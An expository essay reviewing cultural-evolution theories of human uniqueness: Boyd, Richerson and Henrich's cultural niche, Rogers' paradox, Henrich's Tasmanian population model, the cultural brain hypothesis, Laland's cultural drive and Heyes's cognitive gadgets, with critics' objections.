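# The cultural-evolution case that accumulated learning explains human uniqueness

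## Why Boyd, Richerson and Henrich credit culture over individual intelligence

Cultural evolution research treats what people learn from one another as a second system of inheritance, alongside genes. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the ecologist Peter Richerson lead one of the field's main schools, and they use it to explain why a single species of ape came to live in nearly every habitat on land. In *The cultural niche* (2011), they argue that people survive in these habitats because they inherit know-how that earlier generations built up bit by bit. The usual explanation is that people's large brains make them intelligent enough to work out how to live in new places. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, but they argue that no one is clever enough to work out alone how to survive in even one of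 the habitats that foragers occupy.

The argument depends on a distinction between social and asocial learning. Social learning means acquiring behaviour or information from others, by watching, imitation or teaching. Asocial learning means finding things out for oneself, by trial and error or by reasoning. Most skills take some of each. An apprentice potter, for example, watches the master and then learns from failed pots. Cumulative culture is socially transmitted know-how that has improved over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. Many animals learn socially. Young rats, for instance, come to like a food after smelling it on another rat's fur. Cumulative culture is much rarer, and *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* (Boyd and Richerson, 1996) lists only humans and the song dialects of birds as well-documented cases, with some chimpanzee behaviour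 as a possible third.

The school began with Boyd and Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), a book of mathematical models. Just as population geneticists track how common a gene becomes as its carriers reproduce, Boyd and Richerson tracked how common a belief or technique becomes as people choose whom to copy, misremember what they saw and tinker with the result. They also studied gene-culture coevolution, in which genes and culture each change the selection pressures on the other. Henrich, who had lived among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, was publishing with Boyd by the late 1990s and later presented the argument to general readers in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He attributes human dominance to the ability of groups to connect and learn from one another, and argues that accumulated culture drove the growth of the brain.

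### Lost explorers and bitter manioc

Henrich bases much of his case on what happens to able people who lack local know-how. Sir John Franklin sailed in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage, with two ships, a hand-picked crew, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the expedition at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. When food ran short, the men abandoned the ships and set off on foot. All of them died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, and lead from their tinned food may have made matters worse. As Boyd notes in *Culture*, an essay for the Leakey Foundation, 129 men died in a region where Inuit had raised children for at least 700 years.

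The island had plenty to eat; the local name of its main harbour means "lots of fat". The sailors had the same kind of brain as the Netsilik, the Inuit of the area, and about two years to use it, but they lacked technique. To take a seal in winter, a Netsilik hunter found a breathing hole under the snow, felt out its shape with a curved piece of antler, hung a bit of down over the opening and stood motionless, sometimes for hours, until the down stirred. Then he struck with a harpoon whose head came loose on a line. A newcomer can learn this from someone who knows it, but inventing it would be much harder, along with the clothing, lamps and snow houses needed to stay alive in the meantime. Roald Amundsen, by contrast, spent the winters of 1903 and 1904 on the same island, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and completed the passage with his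 crew alive.

Franklin's men and the Inuit both had human brains but differed in what they knew. Comparing them shows that human intelligence without local know-how was not enough to survive, at least for these men in the time they had. It cannot show how much the Inuit's success depended on having human brains, because both groups had them, as did whoever first made a harpoon with a detachable head. Measuring that would require keeping the culture the same and varying the brain, for example by raising a chimpanzee among seal hunters. Franklin's party was also not typical of newcomers, since more than a hundred weakening sailors needed far more food in one place than the small groups in which the Netsilik lived.

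Bitter manioc, a root crop also called cassava, supports the stronger claim that people can depend on techniques whose purpose they do not understand and could hardly discover. The root contains cyanide. Collins (2016), in *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success*, a review of the book, describes how South American groups that have eaten it for generations grate, scrape, separate, wash and boil it, and leave it to stand. A cook who cut the routine short might notice nothing wrong. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, point out that cyanide does serious long-term harm in amounts too small to taste, and the poisoning emerges only after years. Someone who reasoned from experience would drop the steps that seemed to do nothing, save hours of work and slowly poison the family. Copying the whole routine on trust is safer. When the Portuguese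 took the plant to West Africa without the routine, centuries of cyanide poisoning followed.

Some African groups have since developed their own ways of removing the cyanide from manioc, though these are spreading slowly. A population can therefore solve the problem over a few centuries, even if most individuals can't. Nobody recorded how the South American routine arose. Manioc is good evidence that a useful practice can survive without its users understanding it, but weak evidence about how much reasoning went into it at the start.

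### Why copying alone does not help

Rogers (1988), in *Does biology constrain culture*, showed that social learning does not raise a population's average fitness if all it does is spare individuals the effort of learning for themselves. This result is known as Rogers' paradox. Suppose that in a changing environment the right behaviour adds 10 units of fitness and the wrong one adds nothing. Asocial learners always find the right behaviour, but the effort reduces their fitness by 3, so they net 7. The first imitators copy asocial learners without that effort and get nearly 10, so imitators multiply. Imitators use information but produce none, so as they spread, more of them copy other imitators, whose information may date from before the environment last changed. Their chance of being right falls until it reaches 70 percent, when they also average 7 and stop spreading. The whole population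 then averages 7, the same as before anyone imitated.

Boyd and Richerson argue that social learning raises average fitness only where it makes a population better at producing good information. It can do this by letting people learn for themselves mostly when doing so is easy and accurate, and copy others the rest of the time. A hunter who happens to see how ice of a certain colour behaves after a thaw can trust that observation, and copy others in the many cases where he has no clear evidence. Social learning also lets small improvements accumulate. A small random change to a decent bow has roughly an even chance of helping, while a large one usually ruins it, so a learner who starts from the grandparents' best bow can make progress that someone starting from nothing cannot. People who copy the successful can also improve a technique without knowing which of its features matter, for example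 by taking the shape of a bow from one maker and the sinew plaiting from another.

Boyd and colleagues illustrate the process with the kayak keel of West Greenland. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer fixed a wooden plate to the stern of his kayak, in imitation of a ship's rudder, to steady it enough to fire a gun. It worked badly, but younger hunters copied him. Their versions were cruder, and they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment, where the plates happened to work better. Fifty years of small changes produced the modern keel. Both Reimer's reasoning and the crudeness of the later copies contributed to the design.

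### Why cumulative culture is rare

If accumulated learning is so useful, why do other clever, social animals lack it? Capuchin monkeys use tools and have ample opportunity to watch one another, yet laboratory evidence suggests that they do not learn new behaviour by watching. Boyd and Richerson's explanation is that such animals have little to copy. They distinguish observational learning, in which an animal acquires a new behaviour by seeing it done, from local enhancement, in which a youngster spends time where its elders are active and works out the behaviour itself. Observational learning can preserve improvements, but under local enhancement every learner starts from scratch, so improvements are lost when their inventors die.

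In the simpler of their two models, an individual learning alone acquires a useful skill with probability δ, and in each generation the environment changes with probability γ, which makes the old skill useless. The ability to learn by observation lowers fitness by a fixed amount. When observational learners are rare, they see only individuals who learned alone, and the chance that a randomly chosen elder has the skill is δ. When they are common, the skill builds up in the population and the average chance rises to δ / (γ + (1 − γ)δ). For example, if one individual in twenty can master a skill alone and the environment changes once in a hundred generations, the first observational learner has a 5 percent chance of watching someone who has the skill. In a population of observational learners the chance is 84 percent, so the benefit of the ability is about seventeen times as large. The ability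 can therefore bring a large net benefit once everyone has it, yet fail to spread when it is rare. Their second model, in which behaviour improves by degrees beyond what any individual could learn, has the same barrier.

Boyd and Richerson conclude that the ability probably arose as a side effect of something else. They suggest theory of mind, the understanding that others have beliefs and goals of their own, which may first have served to predict what companions would do. Stout and Hecht (2017), in *Evolutionary neuroscience of cumulative culture*, object that this leaves unexplained why such enabling traits are rare, since predicting others' behaviour should be useful to many social animals. They add that the argument assumes, without much evidence, that the mechanisms of social learning require a lot of biological resources.

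The objection is a good one, because the barrier is a reason to expect few species to cross but doesn't indicate which one would. Later versions of the account add the effect of changing environments. Richerson and Boyd suggest that an increasingly variable climate in the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, favoured cultural adaptation. Henrich's *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (2023) credits a change in ecological conditions, with no need for a genetic change to come first. But the climate changed for every other animal as well, so something about the hominins of the time must still have made the difference.

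### The cognitive niche and the cultural niche

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), gives reasoning a much larger role. Other species defend themselves with poison, armour and speed, which change only as fast as genes do. People can overcome those defences within a lifetime by reasoning about cause and effect and by acting together. Pinker argues that reasoning, language and cooperation among non-relatives evolved together because each made the other two more valuable. For instance, know-how is worth more to someone who can trade it for favours, and language makes the trade possible. In his account, ancestors who already had grasping hands, ate some meat and lived in groups were well placed to begin. Stout and Hecht object, as they do to Boyd and Richerson, that this explanation relies mostly on a lucky combination of starting traits.

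One of Pinker's examples is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters smoked the burrow and dug several times in the wrong place. Then one of them knotted the end of a vine and twirled it down the hole while the others listened through the ground for the knot. They dug up the animal on the next attempt. Pinker grants that some of the reasoning came from earlier generations and that the hunters improvised the rest.

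The reply from Boyd and colleagues begins with Rogers' paradox, which shows that making discoveries easy to share does not by itself make a population better adapted, so it cannot be the reason culture helped. They then turn to a prediction on which the two accounts differ. If inventors reason their way to a technique and pass on their understanding, the people who use it should generally know why it works, but often they do not. Women in Fiji, for example, follow taboos that keep them from eating toxic fish during pregnancy, yet they explain the same taboos in quite different ways. Pinker lists the detoxification of plants among the achievements of reasoning, but manioc is an awkward case for that claim.

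The two camps disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pinker also thinks people learn a great deal from one another, and Richerson and Boyd describe asocial learning as a complement to social learning. Asocial learning matters most when an innovation is new, because there are few good examples to copy. The camps disagree about what determines how fast technology improves. Pinker thinks better reasoners make better traps, whereas Boyd and colleagues think they mostly add to the stock of variants from which other people select.

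### Population size and the loss of skills

If know-how belongs to a population, the size of the population should matter. Henrich (2004) modeled this effect in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. In his model, N learners each try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Copying usually falls short, so a learner's most likely skill level is α below that person's. Results vary with a spread β, and a few learners surpass the person they copied, through luck or experiment. Henrich draws the results from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values.

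Two properties of that curve give the answer. The best of N people stands, on average, β ln N above the population's mean. And the mean of the curve lies 0.577β above its peak, so the average learner misses the target by α − 0.577β. Subtracting the miss from the head start gives the change in mean skill per generation:

Δz̄ = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

A skill holds steady when the number of learners, N, equals e^(α/β − 0.577). That is about 616 learners when α/β = 7 and about 4,550 when α/β = 9. The table shows how much four skills change, in units of β, when the pool of learners shrinks from 4,000 to 800.

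| α/β (difficulty of copying) | Break-even N | Change per generation, N = 4,000 | Change per generation, N = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.87 | +2.26 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.87 | +0.26 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.87 | −0.74 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.74 |

Easy skills keep improving, but more slowly, while a skill with a ratio of 8 goes from improving to declining. Occasional reinvention does not prevent the decline, because each new version deteriorates again as people copy it. Read (2016), a critic of the model, calls this a "treadmill of cultural loss", a phrase taken from Michelle Kline and Boyd.

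Henrich built the model to explain the loss of tools in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Europeans later found about 4,000 people there with some 24 kinds of tool and no bone tools, fishhooks, nets or fitted clothing. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all the Tasmanian tools and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers from 7,000 years ago, fifteen for every one in layers from 4,000 years ago, and no bone tools in layers younger than about 3,500 years. Fish bones disappear across the island about 3,800 years ago. Stone tools became somewhat finer over the same period, as the model predicts for easier skills. Henrich puts N at about 800, after leaving out children and the old and allowing for separate men's and women's crafts.

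Other archaeologists have argued that Tasmanians gave these things up because they were not worth the effort in that climate. Henrich answers that the people of Tierra del Fuego, which is as maritime and at least as cold, had bows, nets, barbed spears, sewn clothing and bark canoes. They also had contact with the South American mainland. He adds that chance alone could remove a tool from a small population, but it would not explain why the complex tools were the ones lost or why they did not come back.

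The Tasmanian case has weak points. One archaeologist has suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, though Henrich replies that the other missing tools would still need explaining. Bone tools and fish bones disappear more than 6,000 years after the sea rose, and the model can't be used to judge whether that is too long, because Henrich had no measurements of α and β for these skills. Without them, one can fit almost any pattern of loss by choosing the ratio of α to β afterwards.

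The loss of technology among the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland is better dated. An epidemic in the 1820s killed their older, knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The group was left without kayaks, bows or leisters, which are three-pronged fishing spears. According to Boyd and colleagues, people remembered these tools and could have used them, but could not make them again until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in about 1862. The population fell in the interval and rose afterwards. Henrich's equation describes gradual loss rather than the sudden death of experts, but this case is still hard to explain if clever people can simply work out what they need.

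In 2010 Kline and Boyd tested whether population size was linked to the number and complexity of tools in ten island societies in Oceania around the time of early European contact. Populations ranged from about 1,100 on Malekula to 275,000 in Hawaii, and the number of kinds of marine foraging tool ranged from 13 to 71. Larger populations tended to have more kinds of tool and more complicated ones. The sample is small, and the causation may partly run the other way, since better fishing gear feeds more people.

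In 2016, Krist Vaesen and three colleagues rejected population size as an explanation for cultural complexity. They argued that models like Henrich's link the two only under implausible conditions, such as learners being able to identify and copy the best practitioner available, and that the models' predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic evidence. Among hunter-gatherers, population size had been a poor predictor of toolkits, and environmental conditions had been a better one.

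Henrich anticipated part of the theoretical complaint in his original paper. The pattern held when he used a different bell-shaped curve for learners' results, and letting people copy their parents some of the time slowed the change without moving the threshold. Replying to an earlier critic, Henrich (2006) explained that "skill" in the model also covers knowledge. Defenders of the model answer the objection about evidence by saying that N is the number of people who learn from one another, which a census of one ethnic group does not measure. A band of 300 that trades with its neighbours may draw on the know-how of thousands, so islands make a fairer test than continents. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute with the archaeological record it was meant to explain, because past contact leaves faint traces and archaeologists can seldom say what N was.

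Connections are easier to observe in recent populations. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) use the term "collective brain" for a population whose connected members jointly store and generate know-how. They argue that its inventiveness depends on its size, how its members are connected and how differently they think. They cite a study of American patents from 1880 to 1940, in which more populous counties produced more innovations per head, and more diverse counties produced even more. Because inventive people may move to busy places, the study used immigration that depended on accidents such as famines abroad and the routes of railways.

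In their account, a population can be too tightly linked, because an early solution can spread everywhere before anyone has had time to develop a better one. Their example is the electric car, which made up over a third of American car production in 1900 but largely vanished from the roads for a century after Ford brought out the Model T in 1908.

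## How culture could have enlarged the human brain: Muthukrishna's model and Laland's account

Each member of a population still has to learn and remember a share of what the population knows collectively. Over the last few million years the hominin brain more than tripled in size. This is puzzling, because brain tissue uses a lot of energy and large heads make birth difficult. Earlier explanations concentrated on climate, food or the demands of social life, such as keeping track of allies and outwitting rivals. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), including Henrich, emphasise learning instead. They argue that the benefits of holding more useful knowledge could outweigh the disadvantages of a bigger brain, and that culture could supply enough knowledge to make a still bigger brain worthwhile.

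### How the model works

The model rests on three assumptions. First, all else equal, a bigger brain lowers an animal's chances of surviving or reproducing. Second, bigger brains can hold more adaptive knowledge. Third, animals with more adaptive knowledge die less often or have more offspring. Animals can acquire this knowledge through social learning or by learning on their own.

The simulation starts with 50 groups of 10 individuals, all with tiny brains, no knowledge and no tendency to learn from others. Each generation begins with the birth of offspring, who inherit their parent's brain size, with occasional mutations, along with their parent's tendencies to learn socially and to learn from adults other than the parent, and skill at picking out knowledgeable adults. Groups that know more can support more members.

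The young then learn in two rounds. In the first, each either copies its parent or learns alone. On average, those that learn alone acquire a fixed fraction of what their brains could hold, and those that copy acquire a fixed fraction of what their parent knows. The second fraction is the transmission fidelity. In the second round, which represents a longer childhood, the young can learn alone again or copy other adults, and they keep the result only if it improves on the first. One in ten then moves to another group. Finally, some individuals die, and the survivors become the next parents. Muthukrishna and colleagues ran the model for 200,000 generations, or five to six million years, roughly the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

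The chance of dying depends on brain size b and knowledge a:

d = (b² / 10,000) × e^(−λa/b)

Here λ measures how much knowledge helps survival in a given environment. With λ = 1, an individual with a brain of size 50 and no knowledge has a 25 percent chance of dying. Knowledge of 25 lowers the chance to about 15 percent, and knowledge of 50, which fills the brain, lowers it to about 9 percent. The exponent contains the ratio of knowledge to brain size, so the same amount of knowledge reduces the risk less for an individual with a larger brain. Even when full, a larger brain carries more risk, and an individual with a full brain of size 100 has a 37 percent chance of dying. Selection can therefore favor larger brains only if they also increase reproduction, which is possible because individuals who know more can have more offspring and groups that know more can grow larger.

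Muthukrishna and colleagues draw two hypotheses from this model. The cultural brain hypothesis is that brains in many species evolved to store and manage information, whether learned from others or alone. The cumulative cultural brain hypothesis is a set of predictions about when culture and brain size cause each other to increase, as they seem to have done in humans. Either hypothesis could be true without the other. For example, culture might explain the human brain even if it had little to do with differences among monkey brains.

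### Four conditions for a runaway

Most simulated species ended up relying mainly on asocial learning. A few developed cumulative culture, which the researchers defined as average knowledge so great that an individual with an average brain had less than a 0.1 percent chance of reaching it alone. Four conditions made cumulative culture more likely.

The most important condition was very high transmission fidelity. When the simulation began with asocial learners, fidelity had to be close to 100 percent. When it began with social learners, anything above about 85 percent was enough under a wide range of settings. The difference reflects a barrier that Boyd and Richerson had found: observational learning helps only once others have something worth copying. Muthukrishna and colleagues concede that their model also made it hard for social learning to get started, since a young social learner who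 did not look beyond its parent got no second round of learning.

Reproductive skew, the degree to which the most knowledgeable individuals have most of the offspring, had to be low but not zero. Without any skew, knowing more than one's neighbours brought no extra offspring. Populations with too much skew filled up with big-brained asocial learners, lost the variation that social learning needed to spread, and often died out. The researchers compare the low skew that worked to that of a mostly monogamous society, or one in which adults help raise each other's young. Knowledge also had to bring enough benefit in the environment to outweigh the disadvantages of a large brain.

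The remaining condition was that the ancestors were already good at asocial learning. If it was too weak, there was little to copy and brains stayed smaller. If it was too effective, copying had trouble competing unless fidelity was very high. In a typical successful run, brains first grew because larger brains helped individuals learn alone. Social learners then spread by copying this knowledge instead of discovering it themselves, and brains shrank for a while. Once most of the population learned socially, knowledge accumulated and brains began to grow again.

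This makes individual intelligence a precondition of the runaway. Intelligence also remains part of the process, because bigger brains in the model are always better at asocial learning, even when culture drove their growth. The model therefore gives little support to the idea that culture rather than intelligence made humans unique. It describes how culture could have multiplied the abilities of an ape that was already clever, which is closer to Pinker's position than the dispute between the two camps suggests.

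The model also takes transmission fidelity as given, so it doesn't explain the origin of the condition that matters most. Muthukrishna and colleagues suspect that genes or culture would increase fidelity, but they did not simulate this. Heyes argues for culture, since she thinks people learn to imitate.

### Comparing simulated species with real primates

To test the model, Muthukrishna and colleagues treated the end state of each simulation as a species and compared the correlations among these species with those among living primates.

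| Relationship | Simulated species that learn mainly socially | Simulated species with some social learning | Living primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size and group size | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.48 to 0.61 |
| Brain size and social learning | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.69, or 0.36 allowing for shared ancestry |
| Brain size and juvenile period | 0.17 | −0.08 | 0.61 |
| Group size and juvenile period | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.57 |

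The first two rows match fairly well and the last two poorly. The researchers note that their second round of learning corresponds more closely to adolescence than to the whole juvenile period, so the comparison is imperfect. But they also place capuchins and chimpanzees among the species with some social learning, and for those species the model gives no clear relationship between brain size and the length of childhood. A match on one of the first two rows also nearly guarantees a match on the other. To imitate field studies, which count how often observers see social learning, the researchers multiplied each species' tendency to learn socially by its group size. Among the mainly social learners, the resulting measure has a correlation of 0.98 with group size.

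Even a good match would be weak evidence that culture enlarged the brain, because rival theories predict many of the same correlations. For example, larger groups might have favoured bigger brains for outwitting rivals, and better social learning might have followed. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, examine how researchers might find stronger evidence. In their view, a correlation between brain size and some trait may be spurious, run in the opposite direction, or have nothing to do with selection.

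In *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, Baimel, Juda and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the cultural theory from the theory that brains grew for social scheming. They had 280 children aged three to seven watch two adults play a game in which one divided four stickers between two baskets and the other chose a basket. The children then took the first adult's place. They could copy what that adult had done, or use what they had seen of the other adult's preferences to win more stickers. Over four rounds they mostly kept copying, even when this sometimes left them with fewer stickers. This fits the cultural theory, but how children in present-day Vancouver use their minds may differ from what selection favoured two million years ago.

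### A rival model based on energy

Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner published a different kind of model in 2018. It tracks how a female's body divides energy among the brain, reproductive tissue and all other tissue, both to grow them and to maintain them. The brain uses some of this energy to learn skills, which she uses to get food. Genes control how much of the energy for growth each tissue receives at each age. The model therefore predicts brain and body sizes in kilograms, which researchers can check against fossils.

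Brains and bodies of human size evolved when 60 percent of the challenges individuals faced were ecological, meaning they got food from the environment on their own, 30 percent involved cooperating with others to get it, and 10 percent involved competition between groups. Competition between individuals played little part, which counts against the scheming theory. Muthukrishna and colleagues regard the result as broadly compatible with their own, since they too found that the runaway needs a rewarding environment and weak competition within groups.

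In the model, human-sized brains also required that more skill keep bringing in more food, with returns that diminished only slowly. Culture could explain why the returns stayed high, but this is an interpretation of one of the model's settings, because the model does not represent who learns from whom.

Later work with the model is harder to reconcile with the cultural brain hypothesis. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, found that selection acted on the number of mature ovarian follicles, which determines fertility in the model, and not directly on brain size. Brain size increased because the two traits were genetically correlated. A challenging ecology and what looks like cumulative culture helped to create this correlation. Culture would then still be one cause of the large brain, but not by giving individuals with bigger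 brains an advantage.

This finding depends heavily on how one model represents development. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles report that the model reproduces later species of *Homo* better than earlier ones, and that its simulated Neanderthals reach their final brain size much too fast. They add that researchers have studied only one model of this kind, so no one has yet compared it with an alternative built to the same standard.

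### Laland's account: copying, teaching and language

The biologist Kevin Laland, who now publishes as Kevin Lala, gives a similar account in *Darwin's Unfinished Symphony* (2017), with more emphasis on accurate copying and teaching. He calls the process cultural drive. Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, describe it as a feedback loop. Animals that learn well from one another preserve more of their inventions as traditions. Having more traditions to learn makes learning more valuable, so selection favours still better learners with larger brains.

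Markov and Markov tested the loop in their own simulation, in which groups competed for food and members of each group competed for shares of it. Individuals could learn hunting skills, which helped the group, or tricks for getting a bigger share, which helped only themselves. Brains and culture grew together in some conditions, and runaway growth was more likely when both kinds of skill were available. Because learning to scheme and learning to hunt can both drive the loop, the cultural theory and the scheming theory overlap.

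Part of Laland's case comes from a computer tournament that he ran with Luke Rendell, Boyd and others and published in 2010. Entrants wrote strategies for simulated animals with 100 possible behaviours. Most behaviours had low payoffs and a few had high ones, and the payoffs could change. In each round an animal could try a new behaviour, copy one that another animal was performing, or perform one it already knew. Only performing earned a payoff. Of the 104 entries, the most successful spent little time learning and did nearly all of it by copying. Copying worked well because the animals tended to perform the best behaviour they knew, so a copier chose from behaviours that others had already filtered.

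Copying can therefore benefit even an animal that does not judge what it copies. Laland argues that most animals that copy have no cumulative culture because they don't copy accurately enough, and that teaching can improve accuracy. He thinks language began as an aid to teaching close relatives. A parent gains if its offspring learn, so it has reason to be truthful, which would explain why early listeners trusted what they heard. Even a few signs could make a lesson quicker. The evidence for this argument is indirect, since words do not fossilize.

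Lewis Dean, Laland and colleagues tested for the relevant abilities in a 2012 experiment with groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. They gave each group a puzzle box with three stages, each of which built on the one before and released a better reward. Four groups totaling 33 chimpanzees had 30 hours each with the box. One chimpanzee reached the third stage and four more reached the second. After 53 hours, two capuchins had reached the second stage and none had reached the third. Children aged three and four had two and a half hours, and in five of their eight groups at least two children reached the third stage. The children imitated and instructed one another and shared rewards, and those who received more of this help tended to get further.

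The experiment shows a large difference in what groups achieve, but the children already had years of human upbringing. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* also points out that Dean and colleagues treat cumulative culture more as a consequence of teaching, imitation and sharing than as their cause. Laland's feedback loop requires causation in both directions.

Chimpanzees can also learn more from one another than the puzzle-box experiment suggests. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave two groups totalling 66 chimpanzees a box that none of them worked out how to operate in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the skill. This shows that chimpanzees can learn a skill from a human-trained expert, but not that they can improve it over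 generations.

### How accurate copying needs to be

Small differences in copying accuracy could greatly change how long a skill lasts. If a skill passes from one person to the next and each attempt to copy it succeeds with probability p, the expected number of attempts up to and including the first failure is 1/(1 − p). That is 10 attempts at 90 percent success, 20 at 95 percent and 100 at 99 percent. Halving the failure rate doubles the skill's expected life, which gives people twice as long to improve it or combine it with something else. Hannah Lewis and Laland modelled this relationship in 2012. Muthukrishna and colleagues summarise the result as showing that cumulative culture depended more on accurate copying than on the rate at which people invented, improved or combined traits.

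But the calculation follows a single line of learners. If three people try to learn from each person who has a skill, and the population has room to grow, a skill that starts with one person has about a 76 percent chance of lasting indefinitely, even when half of all attempts fail. A population can make up for poor copying if it has more learners or if people choose the best results to copy.

Experiments suggest that simple technology can improve in this way. In 2020 Amanda Lucas and colleagues passed two kinds of tool along chains of people, 624 in all. Both kinds became more effective along the chains, but teaching gave an advantage only for the more complex kind. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a 2024 review, also reports that teaching and language make cumulative improvement more likely, though selectively copying successful solutions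 can be enough to produce it.

These results weaken the claim that cumulative culture could not begin without accurate copying. They also suggest a solution to a problem in Muthukrishna's model, which required nearly perfect fidelity from the start. Simple tools could have improved first, as their makers copied them roughly and kept the best versions, and the tools' growing complexity could then have favoured better teaching. Laland's argument about fidelity remains plausible for techniques with many steps.

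### Whether culture favours intelligence or replaces it

If people can copy solutions, they have less need to find their own, so selection for intelligence might weaken. In *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence?*, Whiten (2017) calls this a paradox for the view that culture made animals smarter, and asks for a clearer account of when culture favours intelligence and when it substitutes for it.

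A second tournament suggests that judgement becomes less valuable as culture accumulates. Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024), in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, added the option of improving a known behaviour and received 51 entries. Improvements benefited everyone who later copied them, but the improver usually lost more than it gained by making them. The top four entries made improvements only when the gain was likely to exceed the loss. Once a population's behaviours were highly refined, though, a strategy that copied a single behaviour and never learned again could displace these strategies. However, the simulated animals faced no penalty for storing knowledge, so the tournament left out the main reason Muthukrishna and colleagues give for brains to keep growing.

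Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, simulated what happens when social learning first appears. The simulated foragers used features such as colour and spots to learn which mushrooms were safe to eat, and the number of features they could take in at once varied between simulations. Foragers with less capacity needed more help, but their neighbours had the same limits and gave worse information. Taylor-Davies introduced one social learner into a population of 100 asocial learners and compared its lifespan with that of an asocial newcomer, repeating this 500 times for each combination of capacity and complexity.

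Social learning helped foragers of intermediate capacity most, because the least capable had little worth passing on and the most capable could manage alone. In the simplest environments, low-capacity foragers who updated their beliefs from others' cues did worse than those who ignored the cues, because one bad cue could mislead many of their later choices. Foragers who only copied an action did not have this problem, since a mistake affected just that meal. The simulated young inherited no knowledge, so the result concerns how social learning begins, not how culture accumulates. Still, it agrees with Muthukrishna's finding that culture took off among ancestors who were good at learning alone, but not so good that they had no use for one another's discoveries.

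## What individual minds contribute: Heyes, and critics of the cultural account

Cumulative culture needs learners who are good at copying one another. Henrich and Laland expect natural selection to have favoured genes that make people better at it. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks children acquire much of this ability from the people around them. *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (Heyes, 2019) summarises her book from the year before, which argues that culture shapes how people think as well as what they think. She calls a way of thinking learned from other people a "cognitive gadget".

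Heyes uses literacy as her model. Skilled readers have specialised mental mechanisms for turning print into speech, but writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old, too recent for genes for reading to have evolved. Each child must therefore develop these mechanisms through lessons and practice. Heyes argues that imitation, language and mindreading (working out what others think and feel) develop in much the same way.

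Genes still matter in Heyes's account, but their role is more modest. They made humans more tolerant of one another and keener on social rewards, so that children could learn from many adults besides their mothers. They also draw newborns' attention to faces and voices. They expanded abilities that other animals share, such as working memory, self-control and associative learning, which links events that tend to occur together.

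To separate genes from culture, Heyes asks whether a child's surroundings contain enough information to explain an ability. If they don't, genes must supply the rest. If they do, and the ability varies with children's social experience, culture is the better explanation.

This puts her at odds with most of the field. According to *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?*, a central idea in cultural evolution research has been that humans have distinctive capacities for imitation and tendencies to copy prestigious people or the majority. The paper also expresses doubt that most of the supporting research tests this idea directly. Henrich allows that a skill might start out learned and then become partly genetic, as selection favoured people who learned it more easily. Heyes looked for signs of this, such as people learning natural versions of a task faster than unnatural ones, and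 found none. She suspects that what these skills must track, such as local gestures and which people know about what, changes too fast for genetic evolution to keep up.

### How a child might learn to imitate

Imitation is harder than it looks. A boy can copy men who clasp their hands behind their backs, even though he can't see his own hands and what he feels is nothing like what he sees. Many psychologists have concluded that people are born with a mechanism that matches what they see to what they feel, partly because of reports from the late 1970s that newborns copy facial expressions. Heyes objects that this explanation doesn't specify how the mechanism works.

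Her alternative is associative sequence learning. When a baby watches its own hand grasp something, the command to grasp and the sight of grasping are active in its brain at the same time, which strengthens the link between them. Eventually, the sight of someone else grasping activates the baby's own command. For movements that children cannot see themselves make, the paired experience comes from mirrors, adults who copy them, and activities people do in unison. Once children have a stock of linked movements, they can copy a new action by combining familiar ones.

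Training experiments support this account. Adults do not usually imitate robots, but after briefly making the same movements as a robot at the same time, they imitated robots as much as they imitated people. In other experiments, people who had watched someone press a sequence of keys could reproduce it with the same fingers, but not with their thumbs or with their hands crossed. This result would be expected if imitation relies on links between particular sights and particular movements. These experiments show that experience can change imitation in adults, but they are weaker evidence about how infants acquire it.

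Researchers dispute whether newborns imitate. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested babies on 11 gestures and found no imitation of any. Andrew Meltzoff, who had reported the original effect, re-examined the study with colleagues and argued that the babies did copy tongue protrusion. Even if he is right, copying one or two facial movements at birth would leave most imitation unexplained.

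In one of the seventeen commentaries published with Heyes's article, Andrew Whiten doubted that children get enough of the right experience to learn to imitate. He argued that parents spend most of their time feeding, cooking and changing nappies, and he knew of no evidence that they routinely copy a toddler's limb movements. He also noted that chimpanzees and orangutans can copy actions such as touching the back of the head, which nobody is likely to have taught them by imitation. Heyes replied that children need to learn only the basic movements this way, since they can combine them, but agreed that researchers need better records of children's everyday experience.

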